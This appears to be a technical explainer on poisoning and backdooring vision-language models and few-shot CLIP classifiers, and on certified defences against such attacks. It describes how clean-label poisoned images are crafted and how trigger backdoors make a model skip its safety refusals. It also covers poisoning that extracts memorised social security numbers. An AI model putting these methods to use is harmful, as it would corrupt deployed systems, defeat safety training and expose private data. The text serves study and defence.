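In a label attack, one of two kinds that Xu and colleagues tested, the model gives the wrong name for what it sees, such as identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden or a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. A response counted as a success if it mentioned the wrong name and left out the right one. With 50 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on the politicians and more than 80% on the warning lights.

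A persuasion attack trains the model to make a misleading argument about what an image shows. One poisoned model described junk food as nutritious, and another said that playing video games was good for children's physical health. To make the poisoned examples for the junk food attack, the attacker collects photographs of healthy meals, has a VLM caption them, and has a language model rewrite each caption to stress how healthy the food is. Each poisoned example then pairs a true description of a healthy meal with an image that has the features of junk food.

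LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test images, so an attack success rate of 50% on the video-game task would mean the poison had no effect. GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether answers in the persuasion tasks matched the attacker's story, and it agreed with human raters 99% of the time. The raters also found the poisoned models' answers coherent, although slightly less relevant to the picture in the junk-food task. Poisoning hardly changed scores on two general question-answering benchmarks, VizWiz and GQA.

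Poisoned images made with one model's encoder also worked on another model, but less well overall. Xu and colleagues made poisoned images with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 and used them to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. The attack succeeded more often as the poison rate rose, except in the junk-food task with images from MiniGPT-v2.

Ordinary image processing didn't reliably remove the poison. The attack still worked on all four tasks when the trainer randomly resized and cropped the images, and on three of the four when the trainer compressed every image as a JPEG before training. An attacker who expects such processing can account for it when making the images, which made the attack more successful in most of the tests.

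### A correct label with a trigger

Correct labels make an ordinary backdoor much harder to plant. Suppose the contractor puts the mark on photographs of sound welds and leaves their true answer, "no defect", unchanged. With the error figures from the earlier example, the model would learn to link the mark to "no defect" only one nineteenth as strongly from each of these photographs as from a falsely labelled one (0.05 against 0.95), because it can already predict the answer from the weld. For a clean-label backdoor to work, the attacker has to make the trigger more useful to the model than the rest of the picture.

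*CBV* (2026) makes clean-label backdoors for VLMs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, say the diffusion model generates the images that carry the trigger. They classify *CBV* as an attack that poisons through images alone but doesn't work on clean inputs, so the attacker must also put the trigger in the deployed model's input, which *Shadowcast* doesn't require.

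### Poisoning a set of preferences

Jian and Yang attacked a different stage of training. After teaching a model to answer questions, a developer may also train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to reduce invented details or unsafe replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. Each sample has an image x, a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

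$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,q)}\right]\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β sets how strongly a given difference counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers it by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting model, and the rejected one less likely.

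In one of Jian and Yang's tasks, the attacker wants the model to call red traffic lights green. The attacker contributes photographs of green lights, with "green" as the preferred answer and "red" as the rejected one, so every pair is correct. The attacker changes only the pixels, within the same 8/255 limit that Xu and colleagues used.

Feature matching aims at the encoder's output. Jian and Yang aim at the training step. They define a margin M(θ): the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the attacker's answer, averaged over unaltered photographs of red lights. They then alter the poisoned images to maximise

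$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta M(\theta_0),\ \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{poison}}(\theta_0)\big)$$

where θ₀ is the public starting model and the second gradient is the one that the poisoned pairs produce. If the two gradients point the same way, the step that teaches the model to prefer "green" for a green light also lowers the margin for red lights. Once the margin is negative, the model prefers "green" for those too.

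The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen3-VL-2B, in per cent, for several ways of making the poisoned pairs. The clean training set had 12,283 pairs. The number of poisoned pairs was 2% of that (about 246) for the politicians and traffic lights, and 5% (about 614) for the cars.

| Poisoned pairs | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
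| None | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| True pairs with random noise | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| True pairs with feature matching | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| True pairs with crafted images, chosen at random | 74.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
| True pairs with crafted images, chosen by score | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Pairs with the answers swapped | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

Swapping the answers, which a reviewer would catch, worked only slightly better than the full method, which leaves every answer correct. Random noise of the same size as the full method's changes had almost no effect, so the attack depends on how those changes are designed. Feature matching, the technique behind *Shadowcast*, also did badly in this test. Jian and Yang suggest that preferences between answers depend on finer distinctions than class labels do. The poor result doesn't cast doubt on feature matching in ordinary fine-tuning, where Xu and colleagues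 tested it.

They also attacked Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-1B and InternVL3.5-8B, and larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Qwen3-VL-8B was more vulnerable than Qwen3-VL-2B on car colour but less vulnerable on traffic lights. On the junk-food task from *Shadowcast*, a poison rate of 2% gave an attack success rate of 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. At a poison rate of 5%, success rose to 98.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 73.5% on InternVL3.5-8B.

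Poisoning barely affected general ability. In the traffic-light task at a 5% poison rate, Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell from 37.9% to 37.6% on VizWiz and from 57.6% to 57.3% on GQA. Jian and Yang's other measure, which they call clean accuracy, is weaker evidence. It tests the model on held-out pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights, for which the attacker's answer is correct. A model that called every traffic light green would score 100% on the traffic-light test, so the rise from 90.2% after clean training to 97.2% after poisoning doesn't show that the model is unharmed.

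### Choosing what to poison

Xu and colleagues paired their images at random. MP-Nav, a method from 2025, makes the choice of concepts and samples part of the attack. The two rows for crafted images in the table show how much the choice of samples can add. Jian and Yang estimated how far one training step on each candidate pair would lower the margin, and kept the pairs with the highest scores. This raised the ASR by 5.6 to 7.0 percentage points over a random choice, so most of the attack's success still came from the crafted pixels. In a separate test on car colour, one training step on the lowest-scoring pairs raised the margin, which means it slightly improved the model.

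The same scores connect the strength of each poisoned sample to the number an attacker needs. Write a_c for the average score of the clean samples, a_p for that of the poisoned ones, and κ for the level that the combined average must exceed before Jian and Yang's proof guarantees a negative margin. If a_c is below κ and a_p above it, the ratio ρ of poisoned to clean samples must satisfy

$$\rho>\frac{\kappa-a_c}{a_p-\kappa}$$

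As an invented example, suppose κ = 1 and a_c = 0.9. Poisoned samples with an average score of 6 would then have to equal 2% of the clean set's size, while an average score of 11 would halve the requirement to 1%. So 2% of well-chosen samples can have a greater effect than 4% of poorly chosen ones. However, the proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used a more complicated optimiser.

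The pixel changes work best when the attacker knows the victim's model. Jian and Yang assume an attacker who has the weights of the starting model but can't interfere with the training. When they made the images using Qwen3-VL-2B and trained the other three models on them, the attack success rate rose by 12 to 20 points on the politicians, 14.5 to 18.5 on the cars and 41 to 58.5 on the traffic lights, compared with training on the same pairs without the pixel changes. The effect was much weaker than on Qwen3-VL-2B itself.

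### Poison that extracts private data, and poison that protects it

An attacker may want a model to reveal information rather than give wrong answers. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) considers a training set that contains a medical form with a patient's social security number. The attacker knows the form's layout but has never seen the number.

The attacker contributes copies of the form with random numbers in the field where the honest record has the true number. These copies make the model less likely to produce wrong numbers close to the true one, which it learns from the honest record. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that the model can then fit the honest record only by memorising it as an isolated exception. After deployment, the attacker shows the model the form and asks for the number.

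Someone who controlled the training could get this effect by reversing the sign of the loss on the false copies. An attacker who controls only the data instead adds a short string of tokens to the text of each copy. They optimise the string on another model of the same architecture, so that an ordinary training step on the copy resembles a step with the loss reversed.

Al Mamun and colleagues tried the data-only version on three VLMs with 200,000 training samples. They made 100 poisoned samples for each of 100 target forms, or 10,000 in all. Without poison, the models gave the secret a probability above 10% for 1% to 7% of the targets. Poisoning raised that share to 91% for InstructBLIP-4B, 96% for InstructBLIP-7B and 98% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At a stricter threshold of 50%, the shares were 83%, 88% and 90%.

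A secret with a 10% chance of appearing in each answer has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers, but the attacker would still have to work out which of the ten was right. The set-up also favours memorisation because fine-tuning made 20 passes over the data, compared with one in Xu and colleagues' work.

Adding more poisoned samples didn't always strengthen the attack. On GPT-2 Small, a text-only model, 100 poisoned samples per secret raised the probability of one target number to 0.44, while 50 had little effect and 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack.

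They also tested differential privacy, which limits each sample's effect on training and adds noise. It stopped GPT-2 Small from printing the secret number, but they still recovered it by comparing the model's loss on many candidates, and concluded that the standard defence is insufficient. Their results support a narrower claim. The true number ranked first only when the noise was too small to give any finite privacy guarantee. At the strictest setting they tried, it ranked only in the top 100, and the model had become much worse at its ordinary task.

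Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP²-VL*, use poisoning to protect private photographs. Their adversary is the person who fine-tunes the model, for example someone who collects a stranger's photographs from social media and trains a VLM to identify the stranger, their partner or their car. The owner of the photographs alters them before posting, so that a model trained on them learns nothing that applies to unaltered pictures of the same person.

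As in *Shadowcast*, no colour value may change by more than 8/255. The method moves z, the photograph's feature vector after the model's projection, towards its opposite, −z, rather than making the photograph imitate a second concept. A model fine-tuned on the altered photographs learns to associate the person's name with features that no ordinary photograph of that person will produce.

After training on unprotected photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B revealed the person's identity in 94.00% of tests that asked for a general description of the picture. This fell to 2.14% when every photograph was protected, but only to 50.69% when 80% were, because the model learned the person's face from the rest. An owner who wants to prevent a true association therefore has to alter nearly all the photographs, including any that friends have posted, whereas an attacker can add a false association with 2% of the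 data.

The adversary can also clean the photographs first. With every photograph protected, JPEG compression at the stronger of two settings raised identity recovery to 24.40%, and heavy blurring raised it to 32.40%. The second figure is hard to interpret because Miao and colleagues observed that after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat what it had memorised, whatever the input picture showed. The protection also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but they made a separate set of altered photographs for each model, and people posting photographs won't know which model an adversary will use.

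### What checking by eye can find

A reviewer can catch a poisoned sample when its image, question and answer contradict one another, as in the original weld example. The medical-form attack would also be easy to spot, although each form looks normal on its own. Each poisoned text has an extra string of tokens that need not form words, and the set contains a hundred versions of one patient's form with different numbers, which a reviewer would notice after sorting the records by name.

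*Shadowcast* and *DPOison-VL* contain no such contradiction, so a reviewer would have to notice the changes to the pixels. It is unclear how often people can do this. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate the poisoned model's answers, not to pick out poisoned pictures. Jian and Yang used image-similarity measures and an AI judge. By their figures, the typical change was about 5 levels out of 255, and structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was between 0.87 and 0.90. A trained inspector looking at smooth metal might notice a faint texture that a casual viewer of a street scene would miss. Anyone with the original file could see the changes by subtracting one image from the other, but the weld operator has only what the contractor supplied.

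Reviewing the whole dataset can reveal poisoning that checking single samples misses. Fifty pictures of one politician would stand out in a collection of 3,500 general images, even with perfect captions, but fifty extra pictures of sound welds would not stand out in a set of weld photographs. Automatic filters can search for subtler patterns across samples. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 attack set-ups.

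Checking the labels is still worth the three hours because it makes the attack harder. Anyone can write "no defect" under a photograph of a crack, but an attacker who has to keep every label correct needs a copy of the victim's model or image encoder, or a close substitute. If the attacker guesses the wrong model, the attack loses much of its effect.

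## How exposed is a classifier built from a few images per class, and what can be guaranteed?

Suppose the plant operator can't afford 1,000 photographs and builds a classifier from CLIP with five photographs of cracked welds and five of sound ones. In the simplest few-shot method, with K support images per class and x_ci for the i-th image of class c, the class average is

$$p_c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f(x_{ci})$$

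The classifier assigns a new photograph x to the class c with the highest score f(x)ᵀp_c. This score is the average of the photograph's similarities to the class's K support images, so each support image has a weight of 1/K.

In an invented example, a new photograph of a cracked weld scores 0.68 for "cracked" and 0.62 for "sound". An attacker replaces one of the five sound-weld photographs, whose similarity to the new one was 0.62, with an image that CLIP's encoder places almost exactly where it places the new photograph. That similarity rises to about 1, so the "sound" score rises by 0.38/5 to 0.696 and the classifier labels the cracked weld "sound". With 16 images per class, the same replacement would raise the score only to 0.644, and the attacker would need three replacements. The share of the class they must replace is almost the same (20% for one in five, 19% for three in 16), but with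 a smaller K they have to get fewer files into the set.

When a method trains on the support set, an image's influence is no longer fixed at 1/K. A linear probe, for instance, adjusts its weights most for the images it gets wrong, so an unusual poisoned image can have more influence than a clean one.

### Attacks on the support set

The replacement in the weld example is a feature-collision attack. It uses the same feature matching as *Shadowcast*, but targets one test photograph, which the attacker must have in advance. In *FCert*, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) ran this attack, with no limit on how visible the pixel changes could be, against few-shot classifiers built on CLIP and on DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. The attack made the classifiers less accurate than the paper's own method is guaranteed to be under any attack of the same size.

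An attacker who doesn't know the test photographs can try to spoil every prediction. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) altered a fifth of the support images in each class and left the labels correct. They optimised the altered images together to make the classifier fail on a sample of test images, working backwards through the step that turns a support set into a classifier. Accuracy on other test images fell from 53.5% to 7.7% for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday things, and from 78.5% to 7.2% for aircraft, but only from 90.3% to 68.9% for handwritten digits.

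These figures may not apply directly to CLIP. The model was a much smaller network that used the support set both to adjust its image features and to compute class averages. Poisoned support images can't change the features of a frozen CLIP encoder. The support sets also held up to 500 images in total, so poisoning a fifth could mean altering 100 files.

The attack also depended heavily on the attacker knowing the model. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, with half the support set altered and larger pixel changes, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model that Oldewage and colleagues had used to make the altered images. On a model with a slightly different feature extractor, it fell from 40.1% to 28.9%. A method that crafts each image separately, and needs less computation, did about as well on that second model, reducing accuracy to 29.9%. Needing to know the model is less of an obstacle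 to attacking CLIP, because its encoder is public.

An attacker may not need test images. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) describes an earlier method, Meta-Attack, that uses only the model's loss on the support images.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the support images. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) applies six known backdoor attacks to tasks with five classes and five images per class. With only 25 images in the support set, a single poisoned image makes up 4% of the set and 20% of its class, so the 1% poisoning rate that *BackdoorVLM* used by default is impossible.

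### Backdoors in a learned prompt

The best-known backdoor for few-shot CLIP requires the attacker to control the prompt tuning, not just supply a few bad images. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) assumes a dishonest company that offers prompt tuning as a service, tunes the prompt itself and delivers the result to the customer.

Whereas CoOp uses the same learned prompt for every image, BadCLIP uses a small network h, with weights θ, that reads the image's features and produces a different prompt for each image. (An honest method called CoCoOp already worked this way.) The attacker trains this network together with a faint noise pattern δ, the trigger, by minimising

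$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where t is the attacker's target class and y the correct one. A limit on the size of δ keeps it hard to see. The first term trains the model to answer t whenever the noise is present, and the second keeps it accurate otherwise.

In most image classifiers, a trigger can change only the image's vector. In BadCLIP, it also changes the prompt, and therefore the vectors of the class texts, so the vectors of the image and the target class can move towards each other.

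Bai and colleagues used 16 labelled images per class on 11 datasets. They trained on half of each dataset's classes and tested on both halves. The average attack success rate was 99.52% on the classes used in training and 99.02% on the others. On clean images from the training classes, the backdoored model averaged 79.55% accuracy, against 80.47% for CoCoOp and 69.34% for CLIP with a hand-written prompt, so a customer would see a clear improvement over the original CLIP model. A backdoor trained on ImageNet also worked on ten other datasets at least 99.77% of the time.

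The changing prompt was essential for this transfer. When Bai and colleagues repeated the attack with the same prompt for every image, the ASR was still 95.31% on the training classes but only 2.21% on the others.

Sixteen images per class can still add up to a sizeable dataset, since half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 8,000 images. That is small compared with the data used by BadEncoder, an earlier attack that retrains CLIP's whole image encoder. On the STL10 dataset, BadEncoder's attack success rate was 99.96% with 50,000 extra images and 17.39% with 1,000, while BadCLIP reached 98.57% with none.

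These results assume an attacker who controls training. The two terms of the loss have equal weight, so triggered images count as much as clean ones, and the attacker adjusts the trigger as training proceeds. Poisoning any number of the 16 images would not give an outsider the same control, so the results don't measure what an outsider could do by slipping files into an honest customer's support set.

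BAPLe applies the same idea to medical models. Its attacker also learns text prompts and a faint noise trigger together from a small set of images, while keeping the model's weights frozen. The attacker needs the same control over training.

Another attack, by Siyuan Liang and others, is also called BadCLIP. It poisons the image-text pairs used for contrastive training, the process by which CLIP learns to match pictures with descriptions, and so changes the encoders. Bai and colleagues' attack leaves the encoders intact and adds a malicious prompt network. A customer who suspects Bai's attack can therefore discard the prompt network, but one who suspects Liang's needs a clean copy of CLIP.

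### Guarantees from voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given test image, no set of up to T poisoned samples can change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof holds. The classifier's accuracy can't fall below this share under any attack that uses up to T poisoned samples, including attacks not yet invented.

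One way to get a proof is to limit how many votes each sample can influence. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the support set into separate parts, builds one classifier from each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned image lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote. The worst it can do is take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If V₁ and V₂ are their vote counts, the answer cannot change as long as

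$$V_1-V_2\ge 2T+1$$

If ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, the gap is 6, so the answer is safe against two poisoned images but not three. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only four. Splitting the data is a problem for few-shot learning, because ten images per class divided among ten classifiers leave each with about one image per class. A related method called bagging draws many random, overlapping subsets, which produces more classifiers but takes more computation.

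A nearest-neighbour classifier can give the same kind of guarantee without any training. It finds the k support images closest to the test image and takes a vote of their labels. Each poisoned image can replace at most one clean image in that group, so the gap in votes again narrows by at most two.

Both methods throw information away, because a vote records which class came first but not by how much.

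### Trimming the distances

For each class, FCert measures the distance from the test image's vector to each support image's vector, discards the few largest and few smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

Suppose a class has five support images at distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 from the test image. Discarding the smallest and largest distances leaves a mean of 0.30. An attacker who controls one image can best make the class look further away by replacing the closest image with a very distant one. Trimming then removes the poisoned distance and 0.25, leaving 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.35. To make the class look closer, the attacker replaces the 0.40 image with a very close one. Trimming removes the poisoned distance and 0.35, and the mean is 0.25. The mean therefore stays between 0.25 and 0.35, whatever the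 poisoned image looks like.

An ordinary mean gives much weaker protection. Cosine distance ranges from 0 to 2, so a single poisoned image could move the mean of these five distances from 0.30 to as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.66. Nearly all the benefit of trimming therefore comes from limiting the effect of images that make the correct class look far away.

Two poisoned images in the class can defeat this trim. If the attacker replaces the two closest images with two at a distance of 2, trimming removes only one of them, and the mean rises to 0.92. The defender can instead discard two distances at each end, which leaves only the middle one. Two poisoned images can then move the result only between 0.20 and 0.40, but three can move it anywhere because they are a majority of the five.

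The guarantee compares the worst case for the winning class with the best case for each rival. Write R̄_w(t) for the highest trimmed mean that the attacker can give the winning class w with t poisoned images, and R̲_c(t) for the lowest that they can give another class c. The winner cannot change if

$$\overline{R}_w(t)<\underline{R}_c(T-t)\quad\text{for every } c\ne w \text{ and every } t=0,\dots,T$$

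The condition covers every way of dividing T poisoned images between the winning class and a rival. Using any of them on a third class would not help the attacker.

Suppose the distances above belong to "cracked" and those for "sound" are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, with a trimmed mean of 0.50. One poisoned image can raise the trimmed mean for "cracked" to 0.35 or lower the one for "sound" to 0.45. The classifier still chooses "cracked", even if the attacker poisons one image in each class, because 0.35 is less than 0.45. Two poisoned images in "cracked" would change the answer when one distance is trimmed at each end, but trimming two at each end makes the answer safe against any two poisoned images.

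Wang and colleagues also proved that the limit is exact for this classifier, meaning that with one more poisoned image than the guarantee allows, some attack either changes the answer or produces a tie. They found that heavier trimming raised certified accuracy and hardly affected accuracy on clean data. The method is also fast. With CLIP on a set of bird photographs, it took 0.36 milliseconds per test image, compared with 0.34 for plain averaging and 13.92 for bagging.

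### Adding the name of the class

FCert uses only CLIP's image encoder and ignores the class names. Lai and colleagues added them in LeFCert (2025), where the class text acts as a counterweight to bad support images, as it does in LP++. LeFCert scores each class by

$$R_c=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}d(x,x_{ci})+\gamma\,\bar q_c\,d(x,t_c)$$

and the lowest score wins. Here d is the cosine distance between two vectors, the sum runs over the support images left after trimming, and t_c is the class text. The trimmed mean distance between the support images and the class text is q̄_c, and γ is a constant that sets how much the text counts. Since q̄_c depends on the support images, it needs trimming as well. Upper and lower limits follow as before, and so does the condition for an unchangeable winner.

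(The formula doesn't quite match the reason that Lai and colleagues give for it. They want the text to count for more when the support images agree with it. But q̄_c is a distance, so the text's weight grows when they disagree. The proof holds either way.)

The tests of LeFCert used tasks with five classes and ten images per class. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on Tiered-ImageNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects and animals. The attacker may divide the poisoned images among the classes in any way. LeFCert-LD is a variant designed for a weaker attacker.

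| Method | No poison | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned | 7 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82 | 76 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| DPA | 88 | 82 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| LeFCert-LD | 96 | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 |

With three poisoned images, LeFCert guarantees 92% accuracy and FCert 70%. According to the stated protocol, each figure comes from ten random tasks with five test images each, so these are 46 and 35 correct answers out of 50. A second test used 500 images and found a similar gap, with 85% for LeFCert and 64% for FCert. But all 500 came from a single task with one support set, so neither test shows how much the result depends on which images the user collected.

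The first four methods all fall to zero at five poisoned images. The attacker can put all five in one class, where they make up half of the ten support images, though they are only a tenth of the 50 overall. Class names don't protect LeFCert at that point, because the support images also determine how much weight the text gets.

Much of LeFCert's advantage probably comes from relying on the text. Lai and colleagues set γ to 25 and got the best results by keeping only the two middle distances out of ten. Suppose the support images are at a distance of 0.70 from their class text, so that the text's weight is 17.5. If the test image is closer to one class's text than another's by only 0.04, that contributes 0.70 to the difference between the scores. If it is closer to the first class's support images by 0.20, that contributes 0.40. (The distances are invented.)

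Lai and colleagues compared LeFCert with the other three certified methods, but not with CLIP used on class names alone. That classifier has no support set, so poisoned support images cannot affect it, and its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' tests, CLIP with a hand-written prompt scored 96.84% on the everyday objects of Caltech101, and prompt tuning with CoOp raised that only to 98.00%. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, tuning raised accuracy from 56.48% to 92.19%. For everyday objects, then, using no support images may be the safest choice. Specialised tasks such as satellite mapping need the images, and class names give less protection there because CLIP matches them to images less accurately.

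### Weaker attackers, stronger guarantees

LeFCert-LD still gives a guarantee with seven poisoned images, provided the attacker can change each one only slightly. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of an image, uses another model to remove some of the noise, and averages the encoder's outputs. This averaging limits how far a small pixel change can move the image's vector.

Lai and colleagues permit only a very small change of 0.1, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each is treated as a list of colour values. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 such values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255, the limit in *Shadowcast* and *DPOison-VL*, gives a distance of about 12. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks of this size, which a reviewer is already likely to miss. Computing the guarantee also took about an hour for the ten Tiered-ImageNet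 tasks, compared with 5.5 seconds for LeFCert.

Another variant, LeFCert-C, makes no assumption about the size of the changes. It relies on the attacker having to choose one poisoned support set for all the test images, since the best set for one image may be a poor one for another. With four poisoned images, this raised certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet from 71% to 85%. The guarantee applies to the number of correct answers in a batch, not to any particular image. That would suit someone counting cars in satellite pictures, but it's of little use to the weld operator, who needs to know about each weld.

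### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on a limit on the number of poisoned images, which the user has to supply. A limit of four is reasonable if the ten photographs of each class come from ten unconnected sources, but if one contractor supplies them all, a dishonest contractor could poison more than four.

The user doesn't need a clean support set to compute the guarantee. If changing up to T images can't alter the classifier's answer, then restoring the images an attacker changed can't alter it either, provided the attacker changed at most T. The classifier therefore gives the same answer it would have given with the original images, though that answer may still be wrong.

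Wang and colleagues also assume that the encoder comes from a trusted source. Their proof bounds how many distances an attacker can change through the support set, but an attacker who has altered the encoder can change them all. The guarantee therefore does not cover backdoors planted by poisoning contrastive training, or Bai and colleagues' attack, which replaces the prompt with the attacker's own network.

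The guarantees also leave a gap for triggers, because each one applies to a single test image, and the same weld with a mark on it is a different image. FCert can compute a new guarantee for the marked photograph, which would show that poisoned support images don't affect the answer. But if the mark alone moves the photograph's vector close to "sound", the classifier will be wrong even with a clean support set. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that alter both the training data and the test image to future work.

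### From class labels to written answers

Trimming works because the encoder is frozen, so one poisoned image changes only one distance. Fine-tuning a generative VLM with LoRA does not keep samples separate in this way, because a poisoned sample changes weights that the model uses for every input. This also changes how the model responds to clean samples in later training steps, so trimming can't be applied because there are no K separate contributions whose extremes could be discarded.

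Voting doesn't need such a list. If a developer splits the training set and trains a separate model on each part, one poisoned sample affects only one model, however complicated that effect is. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses this approach with LoRA on text-only language models.

They had to deal with two problems that don't arise with class labels. First, each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the second. They therefore have the models vote on every token, and limit the guarantee for a passage to that of its weakest token. Second, many changes are harmless. "No crack is visible" and "There is no visible crack" differ from the first word but mean the same thing, and a guarantee against any change would treat this rewording the same as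 a reversal of meaning.

Ghitu and Wicker separate stability, where the text cannot change at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is usually easier to guarantee. Suppose 500 models cast 250 votes for one token, 200 for a second and 50 for the attacker's. The attacker can change the winner by moving 26 votes from the first token to the second, but must take 118 votes from the two leaders to make their own token win outright.

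In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 parts of 100 and tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the set, to make the assistant choose a different tool. The models' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before tuning. This shows that tuning on the small parts helped, but not how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

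Guarantees for free text were much shorter. When 20 models trained on human preferences between answers were combined using the same simple vote as DPA, an average of about six tokens at the start of a reply were guaranteed not to change if one training sample was poisoned. With nine poisoned samples, the average was half a token or less. A more elaborate vote raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token, respectively.

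Voting also helped against a real attack far too large for any of these guarantees to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a particular company or person. The highest ASR for a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. They still list triggered backdoors among the problems their guarantees do not solve.

For a generative VLM that answers only "defect" or "no defect", the simple vote would be enough, because such answers are effectively class labels. However, splitting the photographs among more models leaves each with less training data. To guarantee an answer against the 20 poisoned photographs in the original weld example, the operator would need 41 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 24 of the 1,000 photographs. Ten models with 100 photographs each would probably be more accurate, but even a unanimous vote would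 be safe against only four poisoned photographs.

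## Does a small fine-tuning set make poisoning easier?

When a classifier averages five support images per class, one poisoned image has a fifth of the weight. In fine-tuning, whether 500 photographs are easier to poison than 50,000 depends on what stays the same as the set grows: the poison rate, the poison count or the attacker's access.

| | 500 samples | 5,000 samples | 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
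| Poison count at a rate of 1% | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Poison rate with 50 poisoned samples | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average number per batch of 16, with 50 poisoned samples | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Poison count if one contributor in ten is dishonest | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |

The last row assumes that ten people each supply a tenth of the set and that the dishonest one poisons everything they supply.

At the same poisoning rate, a small fine-tuning set should be harder to poison than a large one, because the attacker gets fewer poisoned samples. A rate of 1% gives the attacker only five samples in a set of 500, compared with 500 in a set of 50,000. The same access also gives the attacker fewer poisoned samples in a small set. The small set looks more vulnerable only when the number of poisoned samples is the same, since 50 samples make up 10% of a set of 500 but 0.1% of a set of 50,000. The claim that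 small sets are easier to poison therefore depends on whether the share of poisoned samples still matters when their number is fixed.

### The same count in larger and larger sets

The most direct test comes from text-only language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Their training sets mixed ordinary instructions, harmful requests answered with refusals, and poisoned samples, in which a harmful request followed by the trigger received a compliant answer. They always included as many refusals as poisoned samples.

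They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and made one pass over each set. They trained five models for each combination of set size and poison count and reported the median. The attack success rate (ASR) depended mostly on the poison count and barely changed when the clean data increased a hundredfold. One model, trained on 1,000 samples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it.

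The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo when it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, although that model needed more poisoned samples. In another test on the same model, the trigger made it answer in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. This test had fewer repeats, with two or three runs per setting for the smaller sets and one or two for the largest.

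The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, mattered much more than the size of the fine-tuning set. With a set of 1,000 samples, the attack needed 20 poisoned samples to reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised that number to 90.

Training in batches suggests why the number of poisoned samples could matter more than their share of the set. Each update averages the loss over one batch, so one poisoned sample in a batch of 16 has a weight of 1/16 whether the set holds 500 samples or 50,000. A larger set adds more clean batches, but these do little to undo the shortcut because none of their samples contains the trigger. With 50 poisoned samples, about 50 of the 3,125 updates in one pass over a set of 50,000 would include poison, compared with about 25 of the 31 updates for a set of 500.

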